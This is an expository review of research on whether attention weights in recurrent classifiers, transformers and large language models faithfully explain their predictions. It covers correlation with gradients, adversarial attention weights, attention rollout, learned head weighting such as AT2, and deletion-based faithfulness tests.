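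They first compared the attention weights with two attributions, or scores for how much each word contributed to the output. These were the gradient and leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, much as alignment researchers hid source words. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.44 means that the rankings agree on the order of 72% of pairs.

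The table gives average correlations for some of the datasets. A range covers the separate averages for each class.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| IMDb | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Anemia | 0.46–0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |
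| CNN questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| SNLI | 0.31–0.33 | 0.16–0.36 | 0.57–0.59 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words. Attention agrees with the gradient much better in this network, partly because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradient. With the weights fixed, a word in this network can affect the output only through its own term $\alpha_t v_t$, so its gradient is proportional to its attention weight. In a recurrent network, a word also affects its neighbours' hidden states, and its own attention weight does not capture that influence.

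With the recurrent encoder, the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Jain and Wallace thought that attention's disagreement with both should worry anyone who relies on attention heatmaps, though they did not treat these scores as the truth about the model.

Kendall's $\tau$ may make the disagreement look worse than it is, because it counts every pair of words equally, however small their weights. A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and only 45 of them are among the ten most attended words. Most of the rest involve words with tiny weights, whose order may be mostly noise. Jain raised this problem himself in a blog post, according to *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a talk in which one author from each side of the debate looked back on it.

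In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text, and took the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when the model had originally put most of its attention on a few words.

The third test searched for the most misleading heatmap possible. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the prediction almost unchanged:

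$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the prediction. With two classes, it is the change in probability. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 if no token has weight in both, as with (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The search often came close to this maximum.

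"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a review whose author wonders, 15 minutes into a film, whether to leave or sleep, and finally calls it a "waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on "waste". An optimiser found weights that put the attention on "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. A reader who saw a heatmap of the optimiser's weights would conclude that the model based its decision on an auxiliary verb.

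The main exception was the diabetes task, where moving the attention usually changed the prediction a good deal if the model had detected the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, as in the case above with values of 10, 0 and 0.

In an earlier draft, Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. In the final version, they omit this claim and limit their main conclusions to recurrent encoders. They also concede that a text may have several valid explanations, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substituted weights.

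### Removing weights until the decision changes

Attention weights apply to hidden states, so they might rank those states correctly by importance even if they misrank the words. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this weaker claim in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set some of the weights in a trained classifier to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. If attention ranks hidden states by importance, removing just a few of the most attended ones should change the decision.

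Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some of the models applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In these models, Serrano and Smith tried removing the most attended sentence and removing a random one. Removing the most attended sentence usually had a larger effect, as expected. But in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision, even though the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Serrano and Smith think redundancy is part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any of which would be enough to identify the topic.

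They then removed items one after another until the decision changed, and compared the order given by attention with other orders. One alternative ranked the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. The two orders can differ. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when the weighted average is above zero, and three items have values of 0.2, 3 and −1 and weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The average is 0.72. Removing the first item, which has the most attention, raises the average to 1.5. Removing only the second lowers it to −0.04 and changes the decision. Removing items in order of attention would therefore take two removals to change the decision, while following the gradient would take one, because it ranks the second item first for its high value.

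The real classifiers often behaved like this. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient order was first in more than half of all documents. The attention order still usually did better than a random order, so the weights carry some information about importance.

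Even the better orders often required removing a large share of the items before the label changed. The effect was strongest in models that used a recurrent encoder and attended to all the words of a document at once. For some combinations of dataset and ranking, the median document kept its label until nearly all its items were removed. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to a reader, even if it is correct.

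Serrano and Smith traced much of this to the encoder. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixed only neighbouring words, decisions changed much sooner. With no encoder, decisions changed even sooner, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. These results fit the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found in their network without context, and suggest that attention weights fail to explain the role of the words largely because the hidden states no longer correspond to single words.

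*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a similar diagnosis by Mohankumar and co-authors, who found that the hidden states of such recurrent networks are very similar to one another. When they trained a network to keep its hidden states distinct, removing highly attended states changed its decisions more easily.

Serrano and Smith point out that they counted only changes in the final decision, so their main test would have missed a highly attended sentence that only made one of the classes the model didn't choose more likely.

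### Weights from a trained component

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights on two grounds.

The first objection is that a trained component computes attention weights from the hidden states, and the rest of the network learned together with that component. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any trained network would put its attention on "was". The second objection is that finding another explanation does not make the first one false. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". The network computed one particular set of weights, even if it could have reached the same output in other ways.

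Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests. In the first, they checked whether a task needs attention by retraining the same network with equal attention weights on all words. On IMDb, the F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. On the two topic-sorting tasks it fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped both from the later tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The score fell most on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. Jain and Wallace had also found that attention was hardest to change on this task without changing the prediction, at least for patients with the disease.

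The second test measures how much attention varies by chance, by training the network repeatedly from different random starting values and comparing the resulting weights. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely on the diabetes data for patients without the disease, which makes it less impressive that an optimiser could also find very different weights for those patients. This variation is a problem for heatmaps, though, because a developer who retrained the classifier could get a different explanation for the same patient.

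For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The weights set how much each word counted, and the network learned the rest. If the weights point to informative words, they should improve its performance. The table gives F1 scores on the positive class. The first two rows show the original network's scores for comparison.

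| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
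| Simple, weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights are not arbitrary, since they helped the simple network on every task, and helped it more than the weights it learned itself. The last row uses weights from a second recurrent network, the adversary, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. On Diabetes they scored 0.503, between equal weights at 0.404 and the original network's weights at 0.753.

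On Anemia, however, the adversary's weights did as well as the original ones, at 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which most patients are positive and a handful of words are enough to predict the answer. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original there, with a JSD of about 0.58 against more than 0.61 on the other tasks, which may help explain the result. Either way, the test separated real from adversarial weights on three of the four tasks.

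The test checks whether attention falls on words that are informative by themselves, not whether the model relied on those words. The IMDb result shows this most clearly. In its own network, the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, but its weights scored only 0.700 in the simple network. The adversary's encoder had probably moved information about the informative words into other hidden states, where its attention could use it. The simple network receives only the words themselves, so it cannot use that information. The adversary's weights are therefore a poor guide to which words in a review are informative, even though the adversary uses them to compute its predictions.

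The fourth test is the training of the adversary itself, and it answers the first objection to Jain and Wallace. For each text, the new network $a$ minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original network and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how much two sets of weights differ. The first term rewards the same predictions and the second rewards different attention, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Unlike the earlier search, this has to work for all texts with a single set of parameters.

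The adversarial training worked on all four tasks. On IMDb, an adversary whose attention had a JSD of 0.405 from the original model's differed from its predictions by an average of only 0.014. A network trained only to copy the predictions differed by 0.011, so the different attention added just 0.003. Raising the JSD to 0.615 increased the difference to 0.022. Predictions were harder to preserve on Diabetes, where the F1 score was 0.775 at a JSD of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

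Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easily attention can change, but that very different attention can still lead to nearly the same predictions. In one review that praises the "brilliant and moving performances" of two actors, Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary still spread it over several. They cite their adversaries as a reason to doubt that attention provides the one true account of a decision.

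But the adversary is a different network, and two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. If one relies on the hidden state at "waste" and the other on the hidden state at "was", their heatmaps should differ, and both could be faithful. The fourth test shows that nobody can infer a model's attention from its predictions. It gives less direct evidence about whether the original network's weights describe that network.

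### Measuring the effect of the words directly

Bastings and Filippova questioned why anyone would use attention to explain a decision. They observed that in most of the debate, the goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user was a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods, which score how much each input word contributed to a prediction, were designed for that goal. It therefore seemed odd to them that researchers judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients when they could have used the gradients.

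Their main technical argument is that attention weights describe only one point in the computation, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Saliency methods usually follow the whole path from the input words to the output. They also require little code or computation, since a gradient takes one line in common software and one extra backward pass through the network.

The methods do not all measure the same thing, and Bastings and Filippova separate sensitivity from saliency. Suppose an output is $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradient is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the output is more sensitive to the first. But the first input contributes nothing to the current output of 2, and the second contributes all of it. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, which are the actual contributions:

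$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

In nonlinear networks, the gradient can also be close to zero for an important word because the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word creates a text unlike any in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some of the methods give unreliable or unintuitive results. One score per word also cannot show how the words worked together, such as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Bastings and Filippova still argue that saliency methods, unlike attention weights, address the developer's question, even if the answers are imperfect.

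They accept that users with other goals might find the weights helpful, and they consider it worthwhile in itself to study what attention does inside a network. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues add that it would be convenient if attention weights served as explanations, since the model already computes them.

Until then the evidence had been almost entirely experimental. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for a small transformer-style classifier with one layer. For a single attention head, and with $v_t$ again standing for the value that token $t$ contributes to the output, the gradient with respect to the token's input vector is

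$$\nabla_t f = \alpha_t \big( g + (v_t - \bar{v})\, r \big), \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which moving the input vector raises the token's value, and $r$ is the direction in which moving it draws more attention to the token. The factor $\alpha_t$ is why gradients and attention correlate at all in such a model. A heatmap omits the terms in the bracket.

In the three-token example, the first two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, and their values are 2 and 0, so the weighted average $\bar{v}$ is 1. The factor $v_t - \bar{v}$ is 1 for the first token and −1 for the second. More attention to the first would raise the output and more to the second would lower it, but a heatmap of the weights colours them the same.

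Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that hides random sets of words behind a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts without repeated words, a word's LIME score in this classifier is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha'_t v'_t\big),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value of the placeholder at the same position. The score depends on the product of weight and value, so a large weight on a token with a value of zero adds nothing. It can also be negative, which an attention weight cannot. In a review they analyse, LIME and gradient times input both mark "questionable" as counting against a positive label. Attention gives it a high weight but no sign, and ranks "popular" above it, unlike all the other methods.

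This classifier has no encoder before its attention layer. Earlier experiments had suggested that attention weights explain decisions fairly well in such models, but the formulas show that the weights still omit the sign and size of each word's value. The formulas hold for one layer without further non-linear steps, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the approximations may be inaccurate in deeper networks. The formulas also show that a LIME score depends on the choice of placeholder, so it is not a neutral measure either.

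### Disputes over definitions and over facts

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for an output, so they required explanations to be faithful. Jain later acknowledged that they had not made this assumption clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter cited broader definitions under which an explanation only has to be plausible. Under those definitions, a second, equally good heatmap does not count against the first. However, people have to judge whether the heatmaps are convincing, and neither paper included such judgments.

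Later evidence on plausibility was mixed. In their survey, Bibal and colleagues cite a study by Vashishth and co-authors in which people judged whether the three most attended words were relevant to a prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, which Bibal and colleagues take as a sign that such words can form a plausible explanation. But Mohankumar and co-authors found that, on several datasets, much of the attention went to punctuation.

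Whether a faithful explanation must be unique is also a matter of definition. If a review contains both "awful" and "waste", and either would be enough for a negative label, a heatmap that highlights only one might count as a sufficient explanation or an incomplete one. Jain and Wallace preferred a model that highlights both, but accepted that others might settle for one. In his reply to Wiegreffe and Pinter, Jain agreed that several valid causes can exist and asked whether attention shows which one the model used. That is a question of fact, which the substitution tests cannot answer because they measure only whether other weights would have given the same output.

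The two sides also meant different things by an alternative explanation. Jain and Wallace accepted any weights that produced the same output from the same hidden states, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted only weights that a trained network had computed. Grimsley and co-authors went further and, according to Bibal and colleagues, argued that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can isolate its link to the output from the rest of the model. An experimenter can overwrite the weights and keep the hidden states, as Jain and Wallace did, but the dispute is over whether the result is evidence about a network that would never have combined those weights with those states.

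There was little dispute about the main experimental results. Jain and Wiegreffe agree that both searches found alternative weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They could still interpret the same result in two ways, since no one had set a threshold in advance for deciding between them. In one adversarial test, predictions changed quickly as attention moved away from the original, which suggests that the weights matter. But the changes were small in absolute terms, and attention varied a lot between random starts, which suggests the opposite.

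The only finding both sides had accepted from the start was that attention correlates weakly with other attributions, and later work questioned its value as evidence. Neely and co-authors compared attention with five attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, and found only slight agreement among any of them, as Bibal and colleagues report. Neely's group concluded that agreement between methods is not a sound test of any one method. The measured correlations remain valid, but they cannot show that attention is at fault if the other methods also disagree with one another.

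These results may not extend beyond classification. Vashishth and co-authors argue that attention over a single text acts much like a gate that scales each hidden state, and that it plays a larger role in tasks with two texts, such as translation or comparing two sentences. In those tasks, changing the learned weights made the models much worse. Jain and Wallace's own results partly support this, since Wiegreffe and Pinter note that randomly shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions. Much of the evidence came from classifying film reviews and news topics, which are therefore among the tasks where models least need their attention weights.

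## Attention weights as evidence in transformers and large language models

The classifiers in the 2019 debate had a single attention layer, which produced one row of weights for each text. BERT, a transformer encoder released by Google in 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads and computes 144 full tables of weights for each text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small GPT-type model from Meta, computes 512. Anyone who wants to know which words mattered has to choose among these tables or combine them.

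Every layer also mixes the tokens again, so it becomes harder with depth to read an attention weight as a weight on one word. But each layer adds its result to the vector it received, through a residual connection, so some information about the original word stays at its position, though the attention weights do not show how much.

### Large weights on short vectors

Even within one head, a large weight may move very little information. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

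$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, and call this norm-based analysis. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much.

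Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia excerpts through the model, they found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but not smaller weights.

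Length is still an incomplete measure. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector can change something that no later layer uses.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back through the layers to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one table $W$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

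$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

Suppose a two-layer model has to decide whether the verb after "the key to the cabinets" is singular. Consider only "key", "cabinets" and a summary token, whose final hidden state goes to the classifier. Each row below shows where one of these tokens attends in the first layer, before and after adding the identity:

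$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer the summary token's weights are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which become (0.1, 0.35, 0.55). Multiplying this row by $A^{(1)}$ gives 0.395 for "key", 0.275 for "cabinets" and 0.33 for the summary token itself. Rollout ranks "key" first because the first layer had already mixed much of the information from "key" into the vector at "cabinets". The last layer's weights alone would suggest that the model relied on "cabinets".

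Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on this task and compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's weights and 0.71 for rollout through all six layers. But the first layer's weights alone reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from tracing attention back to a layer where each position still represented its own word. On a sentiment model, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for plain weights.

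Rollout ignores the lengths and directions of the vectors, so a separator that contributes almost nothing still counts at its full attention weight. It also skips the feed-forward networks between the attention layers and assumes the residual connection always supplies half of the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what rollout computes, not for how the hidden states change.

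*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates what reaches the summary token regardless of which class the model favours. It would therefore give the same heatmap for "singular" and "plural".

Decoder-only models such as GPT cause a further problem. Their tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the first words of a text lie on more paths and collect higher scores. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would need a correction for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found large artefacts on the last two patches of each image, possibly because of the same restriction on attention. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output.

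### Weights on the end of the sentence

In translation, attention to an uninformative token can still be informative. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) studied a German–English transformer whose decoder often attended to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop where a human would have linked a content word. These cases made up 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer, or 38.7% with the later read-out step, which gives better alignments.

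They suspected that the decoder did this when it could predict the next word from the translation so far. To test the idea, they added a little random noise to the vectors of all the source words, $N$ times, and measured how much the probability of the target word $y_t$ varied:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{(n)}) - \bar{P} \Big)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(n)}$ is the $n$th noisy version of the source, $y_{<t}$ is the translation so far, and $\bar{P}$ is the mean probability. The scale of the noise was 1% of each vector's length. A second score, $C_T$, is computed the same way, but with noise in the translation so far. For example, if noise in the source moves a probability between 0.88 and 0.92 (a variance of 0.0004) and noise in the translation so far moves it between 0.6 and 0.8 (a variance of 0.01), the prediction depends mainly on the translation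 so far.

In the sentence analysed most closely, the prediction of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the translation so far, especially "ladies", and the decoder's attention went to the end of the source. The prediction of the first piece of the name "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source. Across the test set, more than half the attention went to the end tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals.

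The end-of-sentence token has a value vector of almost zero length in every head, so attending to it adds almost nothing from the source, and the residual connection passes on what the decoder already had. The choice of token is arbitrary, since in one of five training runs the full stop served this purpose instead.

A heatmap that links "gentlemen" to a full stop is wrong as an alignment, but it still describes the decoder accurately if the reader knows that attention to the full stop means the decoder is taking nothing from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention largely explains the model's predictions, but their evidence is mostly correlational. They masked the end tokens when extracting alignments, which lowered the error from 47.7% to 39.3%, but they did not force the decoder to attend elsewhere while it was translating.

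### Learning which heads to trust

If heads have such different functions, averaging their attention weights is a poor way to find out what influenced an answer. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn from data how much each head should count. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores how much each "source", which may be a sentence or a single token of a document, influences a language model's output.

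Training starts with ablations. For each of 2,000 example texts, the researchers removed every source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads. They recorded the probability $f(v)$ that the model still gave to its original output, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed and 0 if it went. They repeated this 32 times per example. AT2 then learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$:

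$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i), \qquad \hat{f}(v) = \sum_i v_i\, \tau_i$$

The feature $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the head's attention to all the tokens of source $s_i$, averaged over the output tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predictions $\hat{f}(v)$ and the log-odds of the recorded probabilities. Computing the score $\tau_i$ of a source in a new text then requires only the attention weights.

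Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and gives two sentences attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while another has a coefficient of 0.1 and gives them 0.05 and 0.6. Averaging the attention weights ranks the second sentence higher, at 0.35 to 0.175, whereas AT2's weighted sum ranks the first higher, at 0.605 to 0.26.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They also used it to trace the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model back to the model's written "thoughts". They compared AT2 with average attention, with gradients, and with a separate linear model fitted to 32 to 256 new ablations of each text. To evaluate the methods, they measured how much the output's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. They also computed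 the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations.

AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients and came close to the separately fitted models, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attends to the distances of his three field goals, while average attention is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers.

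Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the language model. Scoring a text then takes less than half the time of one run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate model for each text takes at least 32 runs per text for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 texts.

AT2 is the best evidence so far that attention weights contain reliable information about what an answer depended on. But that reliability comes from the ablations and extends only to the effects they measured. Because the scores are additive, they cannot represent cases where either of two sentences would be enough on its own. A high coefficient also doesn't show that a head carries the information, since its weights may only correlate with those of the heads that do.

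### Image regions in reasoning models

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models that reason in writing about an image, in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. Their system, vStream, divides the image into regions such as objects and blocks of text, and scores the regions while the model is still writing. It learns one coefficient per attention head from 32 random maskings of each training image. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task. The three other models they tested had similar results.

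| Method | LDS | Fall in log-probability, top five regions | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (traces relevance backwards through the layers) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Average attention does only slightly better than random scores. Random scores should have a correlation near zero, but theirs is 0.31, so the LDS column is safer for comparing methods than for measuring accuracy in absolute terms.

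The coefficients transfer less well between tasks than AT2's did. Those learned on mathematics scored 0.72 on mathematics but 0.54 on documents, and only training on a mixture of all the tasks restored the full score on every task. Kang and colleagues also trained on cases where the model's final answer was correct. When the model went on to give a wrong answer, the predicted effects began to match the actual effects less closely after about a fifth of the reasoning. They suggest using this drop as an early warning, but it also means the scores are least reliable in the cases a developer most wants to investigate.

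### Changing the weights

AT2 and vStream predict what happens when text or image regions disappear. They leave open what would happen if the attention itself changed. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in four small language models. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context across a sentence, and whether more attention to them would help further. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens, in every layer and head, before the softmax:

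$$\alpha'_{qj} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left( \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_j \right), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function word or punctuation mark} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that the head compares, and $d$ is their dimension. With $\delta = 2$, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in relative terms, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

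The models' behaviour did not improve correspondingly. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, though that result is based on two runs. By contrast, inserting extra commas between content words harmed GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did, and it improved the ranking of the correct word in Llama 3.2 3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help because of what the layers compute at those words' positions, not because of how much attention the words receive.

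Another possible explanation, based on norm-based analysis, is that these models give common words short vectors, as BERT does, so extra attention to them would add little. The experiment also raised attention in all heads, including those that AT2 would have ignored, so it is stronger evidence against average attention than against a well-chosen combination of heads. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

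They also argue that fading attention does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their comparison between models does not support this. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention had faded less, ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. The results within each model are better evidence, because both models retrieved more facts at longer distances while their attention fell, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

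### Deletion tests in decoder-only models

Most evidence about whether an attribution is faithful comes from deleting the highest-scoring words and observing how the output changes. Softer tests avoid the unnatural texts this produces by keeping each word's vector with a probability equal to its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show that this creates a new bias, because the tests keep more of the text for methods that give generally high scores.

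On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17. Random scores did better on the test of whether the kept words are enough to preserve the output, with 0.132 against 0.052 for raw attention. They beat every method except the one Huang and Chan propose, which kept 62 words. The problem is especially serious for decoder-only models, which generate an answer token by token, because the spread of scores can vary greatly from one token to the next.

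Their remedy raises the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.01 keep 13% of a two-word text on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 30%. When every method kept the same share of words, random scores were the worst at preserving the output, but most methods beat them only when more than half the words remained.

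How well raw attention ranks depends on the test. With ordinary deletion on three datasets, the last layer's weights ranked first of nine methods on Mistral 7B. In the controlled removal test, which covered two more datasets, they ranked fourth on Mistral and seventh on Llama, below random scores. The low rank on Llama is due to one dataset of yes/no questions, where removing some of the words often changed the output more than blanking the entire text, which pushed the scores above 1. Across the other four datasets, raw attention averaged 0.567 and ranked second.

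Deleting words also makes a transformer recompute its attention, so the test partly measures how well the model can compensate for the missing words. Huang and Chan therefore ran a version that kept the attention weights from the original text, and several methods consistently did better than raw attention. This version measures which words the model used with its original attention, while the version with recomputed attention measures which words it could use.

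AT2's tests removed the same number of sources for every method, so they avoid the worst of this bias. But AT2 was trained on the same kind of ablation used to evaluate it, an advantage that average attention and gradients did not have.

### Attention as a legal explanation

Developers still present attention weights to users as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the facts of a court case and predicts which laws apply. Each law has its own three attention heads, which weigh the sentences of the case. When the system predicts a law, it shows the user the sentence that received the most attention from each head, up to three sentences in all. For the Indian law against theft from a dwelling, it might show a sentence about an open room and missing machinery.

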